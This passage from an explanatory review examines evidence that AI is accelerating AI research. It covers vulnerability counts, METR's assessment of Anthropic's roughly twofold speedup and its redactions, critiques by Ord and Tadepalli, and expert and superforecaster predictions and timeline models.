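| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

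Few of the Microsoft reports mention AI, so either the company seldom credits it or something else caused much of the rise. The more serious categories also grew, though less than the others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. People have also spent much more money on searching for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them, so the higher count reflects more searching as well as better models.

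METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, though the acceleration is hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics preprints in July 2026, twice as many as in January, but the number of papers is a poor guide to their value. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems. AI helped solve two of the problems and half of a third between January and mid-August 2026, which METR considered weak evidence.

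METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the closest of the three fields to AI research. It followed seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial program for planning problems, and the time needed to train two small AI models. AI had contributed to both training records, but the pace did not change in any of the seven as it had in security. METR found this puzzling because one research team had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known result on every problem it tried.

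METR offers possible reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent more on AI in some fields, or AI may be better suited to some kinds of problem. Some records may be too patchy to show a change. AI companies also have good reason to keep better training methods secret, whereas people who find a security flaw usually have to report it before anyone can fix it.

### The NanoGPT speed record

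One of METR's seven records, the NanoGPT speedrun, can be examined more closely because every contributor's code is public. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight chips as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Some of their ideas were later used to train much larger models. For example, Muon, a training method from the third record, helped to train the Chinese model Kimi K2.

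METR (2026) classified each record by how original its idea was. Simple or moderately difficult changes, such as switching to a newly released software library, accounted for about 21-fold of the speedup. Four records list an AI agent as a contributor, always alongside a person, and none of the four contained a deep idea. But one agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

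These four records resemble a random sample of recent human ones, so they can't show whether AI's ideas are shallower than people's. Contributors also did not say how much computing power the agents used, how many attempts failed, or how much a person guided them. The pace of the records is just as hard to interpret, because uncredited AI use might explain why there was little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress afterwards.

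A controlled test avoids some of these problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. METR then estimated how much one could spend on each model before human labour became the cheaper way to make further progress. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were meaningfully above zero. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. The newer models were clearly better at this work, but by mid-2026 they could still replace only a small amount of expert labour on a problem that experts had worked on for two years.

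### Revenue and chip prices

Todd's review also reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this faster growth comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company sped up.

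The price of renting AI chips had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months. Todd would expect prices to rise if better algorithms were increasing the value of each chip faster than manufacturers could supply new ones. But a surge in demand for coding agents would also raise prices, even if the pace of research hadn't changed.

### Models and methods that companies keep to themselves

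Public records also miss much of what happens inside AI companies. Epoch's index dates a model from its release, although the company may have used it for months by then, and omits models that are never released. Companies often keep better methods private, and the gains from those they announce are hard to combine into a total. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that an AI system had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that one of its models had helped make text generation over 15% more efficient. Companies choose which successes to announce, so these reports do not show how common such successes are.

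The difference may be large. In September 2026, the public index was still on its earlier trend, but METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data, which included unreleased models, that the company was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before.

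## What did outside evaluators find inside Anthropic?

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after studying internal data that outsiders almost never see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication, so readers can check only part of the argument.

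### Eleven weeks of access

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

Long extracts quoted by thezvi list what Anthropic shared:

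- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers;
- records of how much more efficient its training methods had become, and of how much compute it used for training;
- headcount, and which employees had contributed which advances;
- the amount of code written and the amount spent on running AI agents;
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

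METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic declined a small number of requests for information. Two of its researchers collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speedup, but their involvement meant that METR relied partly on the company to interpret its own records.

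METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. METR did learn when each one became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place them on the same timeline as released models. These dates matter because moving one model's date by a month can change the estimated growth rate by a third, as the dispute over Mythos Preview showed.

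### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and could say where redactions affected them. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. METR warns that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than it would like.

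Readers might not have reached a firm conclusion even if they had seen the evidence. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which to protect its business. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's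 hard to say exactly how much".

### How much faster

METR's published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the public capabilities index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8). At the new rate, Anthropic makes about as much benchmark progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). If the old trend was about 13.6 points a year, as Anthropic estimated in the spring, Model 4's lead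 over Opus 5.5 equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate.

Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR also made a separate, overall estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving on "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. This estimate drew on everything the team saw, including the redacted evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project thought the models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

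Press reports have given several different ranges for these results. The ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty:

| Estimate | Central figure | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI growth, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score (95% interval) |
| AECI growth, other ways of doing the analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed |
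| AECI growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR |
| AI's share of the current acceleration | About 80% | "Substantial" uncertainty, no figures | – |

Even the lower end of the 1.5 to 2.8 range is a large acceleration, but Brinsa points out that the range covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores and leaves out the choice of models. It also depends on the scale used. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the gaps between models grow or shrink, and the estimate can be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show which is right.

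80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit that covers AI risk on its podcast, adds that METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. It says almost every version of the analysis gave around twice the old pace. If so, results near 1.1 times the old pace were unusual.

METR gave no probability that the true figure lies between 1.3 and 3, so the range is looser than a confidence interval, although thezvi calls it one.

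### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

A notable acceleration surprised METR's team. Improvements usually get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on compute, so a company would normally need a large increase in something else to speed up this much. METR considered what that could have been.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the faster progress. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, and steady growth would have kept progress on its old trend. Compute could have made the trend steeper only if its growth had sped up, and METR had the internal figures to check for that.

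The timing fits AI assistance reasonably well. 80,000 Hours points out that the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a model released that autumn was mostly developed earlier, when AI helped much less. METR therefore thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

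Those other causes could include hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. 80,000 Hours argues that any of these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. That argument is stronger for a breakthrough than for hiring, because new employees keep contributing after they arrive. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR saw the headcount data, but outsiders can't tell how it weighed that data.

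Other employees described how AI had changed their work. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another said the team had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Amdahl's law is too pessimistic when working habits change in this way.

For now, AI mainly assists people. Staff told METR that research done entirely by AI had not yet made much difference, though they saw early signs of such work in several parts of model training. According to Anthropic figures reported by 80,000 Hours, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

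Overall, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace had doubled, then without AI Anthropic would have been progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, which gives a progress speedup of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The progress speedup would be larger if the pace would have fallen without AI as ideas became harder to find.

#### The twelvefold poll

In October, Anthropic's staff reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

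METR treated the figure as very weak evidence. Staff answered informal polls on Slack by clicking emoji, so they probably gave the question little thought. Infobae also notes that one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's more formal surveys for offering answer options that were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

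The poll is also hard to reconcile with METR's other estimates. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, a progress speedup of 1.7 with no extra chips requires a researcher uplift of about 2.5 to 5, depending on whether the rule covers all progress or only the search for better methods. The poll's figure of 12 is far above that range. The change between polls may be more informative than the level if people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, but nobody has tested whether they do.

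#### Compute for experiments

The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that Anthropic has sped up, but disputes how much of this is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them, and those chips then account for part of the speedup.

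He too uses Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55. If AI doubles Anthropic's useful labour, and Anthropic also has twice the research compute it would otherwise have had, research goes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make research 1.46 times as fast, so it accounts for a little under half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%, and says this conclusion does not depend on the exact formula.

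If the share were 50%, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.5 times its old rate even without AI, and the progress speedup would be 1.3 instead of 1.7. But the two figures partly reflect different ways of counting. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the AI labour nor the extra chips, and one could reasonably credit AI with both. The distinction matters less for regulation than the fact that the speedup depends on chips. Tadepalli argues that his result supports rules that restrict research compute.

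### The search for bottlenecks

METR also considered whether a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments might stop progress. It saw no evidence that this would happen in the next 12 months. It saw no strongly diminishing returns either, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

METR has little confidence in this finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times over eleven weeks as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and might have changed again with more time. METR says it may have missed important bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check whether any are missing.

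METR's conclusion is also limited to whether compute will stop progress within a year. Compute can slow research without stopping it, as it does in most of the formulas discussed earlier. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute supplied much of the acceleration, Anthropic may have avoided a bottleneck by buying more compute, and would have to keep buying more. That would be consistent with METR's conclusion.

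### A single jump or a lasting change

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the AECI scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, after allowing for a one-off jump in ability from Claude Mythos's training run. That run was much bigger than those for earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring such a jump. 80,000 Hours calls Ord's reading of the scores the strongest criticism it has seen.

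A single unusual model could account for much of the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 times the old rate, especially as the steeper trend covers only a year. If the old rate was about 14 points a year, that difference is 7 points over one year, and Anthropic had put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also described the model's gain over Opus 4.6 in dramatic terms.

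Ord's reading and METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster can both be right. A company that increases its compute steadily over several years may still use it unevenly, with one very large run after several modest ones. Scores would then rise in steps, and a trend fitted across one step would look too steep.

Later models can help distinguish the two explanations, because scores should return to the old rate of growth after a one-off jump but keep moving further from the old trend if the pace has changed. METR's newest data support the second explanation to some extent. Brinsa reports that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, and adding newer models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Another year of scores would allow a much stronger test of the two explanations.

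Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks METR based its conclusion only on a graph, but accepting it means trusting evidence that nobody outside the two organisations can examine. Ord's figure also lies within the range that METR said would not surprise it. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the progress speedup from AI is about 1.3.

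### Anthropic and its rivals

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Ord also arrived at 1.4, but in a different way, so neither result confirms the other.

METR offers possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or the company may have been behind its rivals and then caught up, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from an unusually slow start. Or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor standard for judging Anthropic's.

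The public scores described in the previous section give some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up after a slow start. The slow start could matter because an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6 if Anthropic's normal rate was a fifth higher than the rate METR measured for 2024 and 2025.

According to 80,000 Hours, Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. His initial scepticism and later criticism of METR's figure for AI's share make his check somewhat more credible. But he couldn't use public data to test the part of the estimate that depends on Models 2, 3 and 4.

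### Tasks with clear answers

METR's estimates apply to well-specified tasks. The acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work. The three expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But if the chasm is growing, a doubling on the AECI could come with a much smaller change in AI's performance on the work that the index leaves out.

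Some of that work is part of AI research, such as choosing which experiments to run. AI could make coding very fast while people still made those choices at their usual pace.

METR replies that benchmarks can also understate progress. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started improving much faster, even though AI is now helping to solve Millennium Prize Problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This is good evidence that test scores can miss important gains, but weaker evidence about messy work, because mathematical problems are stated precisely and other people can check the proofs.

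## What do forecasters expect, and how good have they been?

METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace surprised many people who forecast AI progress, and within days some had brought their predictions forward by a year or more. Their earlier forecasts came from surveys of experts and from models that extrapolate current trends.

### The pilot survey of 2025

METR ran its August 2025 survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast as in 2018–2024 for some two-year period before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

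The question did not specify a cause for the faster growth, so a surge in spending on chips would count as much as help from AI. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to speed up that much. They thought improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

Participants then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI had reached various milestones. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. The groups had apparently disagreed mostly about whether AI would get that good at research. Even assuming it would, both groups thought the pace was unlikely to triple.

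The experts' median forecast hardly changed, which is odd. They may have expected such AI anyway, or thought it would make little difference to the pace. But with eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so the small change could also be due to chance in who took part.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought they would learn much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems, because many of them already expected this by 2027. The experts would have considered a tripling more likely than not if specialists had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

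The two groups still disagreed about what would happen to society. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every outcome, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' remained very low.

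The written explanations show why. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AI had reached human level across most kinds of work, and expected such AI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether a tripling implied human-level AI, and they expected physical limits, technical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. A month-long research test could settle whether AI is good at research, but not how fast anyone can build power stations.

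METR calls the results only suggestive. Participants seem to have understood the key terms differently, despite a careful definition of effective compute. Their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also not a representative sample. One of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and some had experience mainly in forecasting.

The event they were forecasting now looks more than 8% likely. Epoch's capabilities index rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024, so three times that pace would be about 25 points a year. The industry's best public models have recently gained about 14 points a year, but Anthropic may already be near 25. If its old rate was 13.6 points a year on its own index and METR's 1.9-fold estimate is right, it is now gaining about 26. However, the two indexes are not identical, Epoch's data start only in late 2021, and the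 faster pace would have to last for two years.

### A larger panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains, its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was meant to shed light on whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion in capabilities. It approached this through related quantities that are easier to check:

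| Question | Median expert's forecast | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 | A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030 |
| Company value per employee at top AI companies ($14.2 million in late 2025) | $20 million by the end of 2030 | For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more |
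| When three companies with at most five full-time staff will each be worth $10 billion | 50% chance by the end of 2032 | 2031 for the public and 2033 for superforecasters; all three groups gave 5% by the end of 2027 |
| Capacity of very large data centres (36 gigawatts in 2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 | 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public |

The first forecast proved too low soon after the survey closed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The institute concluded that the typical expert was substantially underestimating progress.

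The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15, and that each of the leading models had solved one when the survey opened. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecasts were too low, but we can't tell by how much from this benchmark alone. Better evidence comes from an earlier paper by the institute, which found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

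### Dates from the AI Futures Project

The dates that models of AI progress produce depend on inputs that people choose. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its dates assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, without a deliberate slowdown.

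The group's original model used METR's time horizons to set how capable an Automated Coder had to be. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether horizons will keep growing exponentially or start growing even faster. Kwa found that changing the assumption about growth could move the forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. It gave the coding method the most weight. The simplest version of that method assumes that the gain from AI (the speedup minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. The forecast depends on three numbers: the speedup today, how long the gain takes to double, and the speedup an Automated Coder would provide.

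Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 times, 5 months and 20 times. The gain is 1 today and has to reach 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the middle of August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives quite different dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
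| Speedup today is 1.2, the upper estimate from METR's trial | May 2029 |
| Speedup today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| Automated Coder provides a speedup of 32 | September 2028 |

The date ranges from May 2027, with the fastest value for every input, to June 2031, with the slowest. The required speedup matters least, because doubling it delays the date by only about one doubling time.

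The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is an average from a different poll. Because the first figure is so close to 1, a small error in it changes the growth a lot. The gain (the speedup minus 1) rose 12-fold if the early speedup was 1.25, 30-fold if it was 1.1, and 6-fold if it was 1.5. This weakens the AI Futures Project's argument that exaggeration would not matter much unless it had been increasing. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

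All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, which makes the agreement less reassuring. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards dates they already believed. Lifland also saw the results of the simple coding model before setting his inputs.

Halstead and Lifland then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the chances to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which put a similar milestone in December 2028, and he now considers his own guess of 2030 the better forecast.

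### Kwa's simpler model

The model in Kwa's February 2026 note for METR has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and gives a median date of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates the last part of the work and that people cannot switch to the tasks that AI does best.

In Kwa's model, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Its steepness is one of the two inputs that most affect the date. At the steep end of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much. At the shallow end, the same steps take 67 times and about 240 million times as much. If effective compute keeps growing at the model's starting rate of 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99%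 takes 2.7 years at the steep end and 7.5 years at the shallow end, before counting any help from AI.

The other important input is how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The relative weight of labour and compute matters much less, because both grow fast in the model. Kwa found that only a shallow curve combined with steeply diminishing returns would push the date past 2036. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

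The model's inputs are educated guesses that Kwa took from other models and from asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. He could not test the model on earlier years because AI had automated so little research before 2025. One commenter on the METR note thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the range as much as Kwa hoped.

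Kwa also assumes much faster growth in compute than the expert panel's forecast might suggest. He assumes compute will grow 2.6-fold every year until 2029, while the panel expected data centre capacity to grow 2.6-fold over six years, or about 17% a year. Compute can grow faster than data centre capacity because chips get more efficient and AI companies can take a larger share of that capacity. But a slowdown in the data centre boom would still be a reason to expect a later date than Kwa's.

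In February, his model assumed that AI gave researchers an uplift of 1.33 to 2. His later central estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5, which would correspond to AI doing 60% of research tasks in the model. The model already predicted part of that rise, so the higher estimate doesn't by itself imply an earlier date.

### Predicting what companies will report

Forecasts of when a company will cross its own threshold are much rarer. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), covered the two levels in Anthropic's policy at the time. By November 2025 the forecasts were 14 August 2027 for AI R&D-4 (the entry-level researcher) and 22 February 2028 for AI R&D-5 (the doubling of progress). Only two people had made forecasts, so the exact dates mean very little.

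Anthropic then abolished both levels in February 2026, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold that replaced them. If one treats the new threshold as equivalent to AI R&D-5, the forecast date was 15 months too late. A forecaster could have predicted AI progress correctly without foreseeing that Anthropic would change its thresholds.

In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its machine learning research thresholds before the end of 2027. This is one service's estimate, not the median of a group. FutureSearch started from the company's statement that its latest model had reached neither threshold, then raised the figure slightly after considering the progress expected at other laboratories. The estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic.

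Another of its forecasts depended heavily on wording. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that the announcement met the definition in its question, mainly because the definition required the system to be autonomous. A better model of AI progress would not have removed this uncertainty, because it was about what had already happened.

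### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

A good record on short-term questions would be some reason to trust the longer-term forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. The respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

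| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
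| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were impressively close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch calculates that even with the correct figure and fairly fast growth, they would have forecast only about $19 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High, which it did. Events with a 30% chance often happen, so this counts against them less than the revenue forecast does. But Epoch also found that many had misjudged how much AI could help people without expertise.

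People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted short-term progress about as accurately as those who expected them later, which makes it hard to use short-term accuracy to choose between long-term forecasts. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean for real research. Unlike RE-Bench tasks, much of the work inside an AI company is not self-contained and does not give quick feedback.

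Doing well one year did not guarantee doing well the next. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third of the 421 and made new predictions on 14 January 2026. With ten months of the year still to go, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

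Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts are especially useful because he predicted the speedup itself. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), he estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were 1.6 times as productive with AI as without it, up from about 1.4 at the start of the year. He estimated that overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because it also depends on other work and on compute. For 2026 he expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi.

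METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

Greenblatt may have been less wrong than he thinks. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or of 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in either case, the progress speedup is between 1.2 and 2.1, and the bottom of that range overlaps with his forecast. Toby Ord's lower reading of the test scores would put the speedup at the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt's central expectation was probably too low, but the measurement he compares it with is very uncertain.

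Greenblatt has also revised his views in both directions. In August 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he moved his forecasts later because progress that year had not been unusually fast. He thought fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. Later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or decades. He limited this to tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check.

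### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts once that year, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the group judged that events were unfolding at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

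Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Halstead had given only a 60% chance that an Automated Coder, which is easier to build, would arrive by January 2030. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

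Others changed their minds by different amounts. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris saw about a one-in-three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Nobody will be able to score that forecast because it has no number. The magazine found that even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, most think those risks are more likely years away than months.

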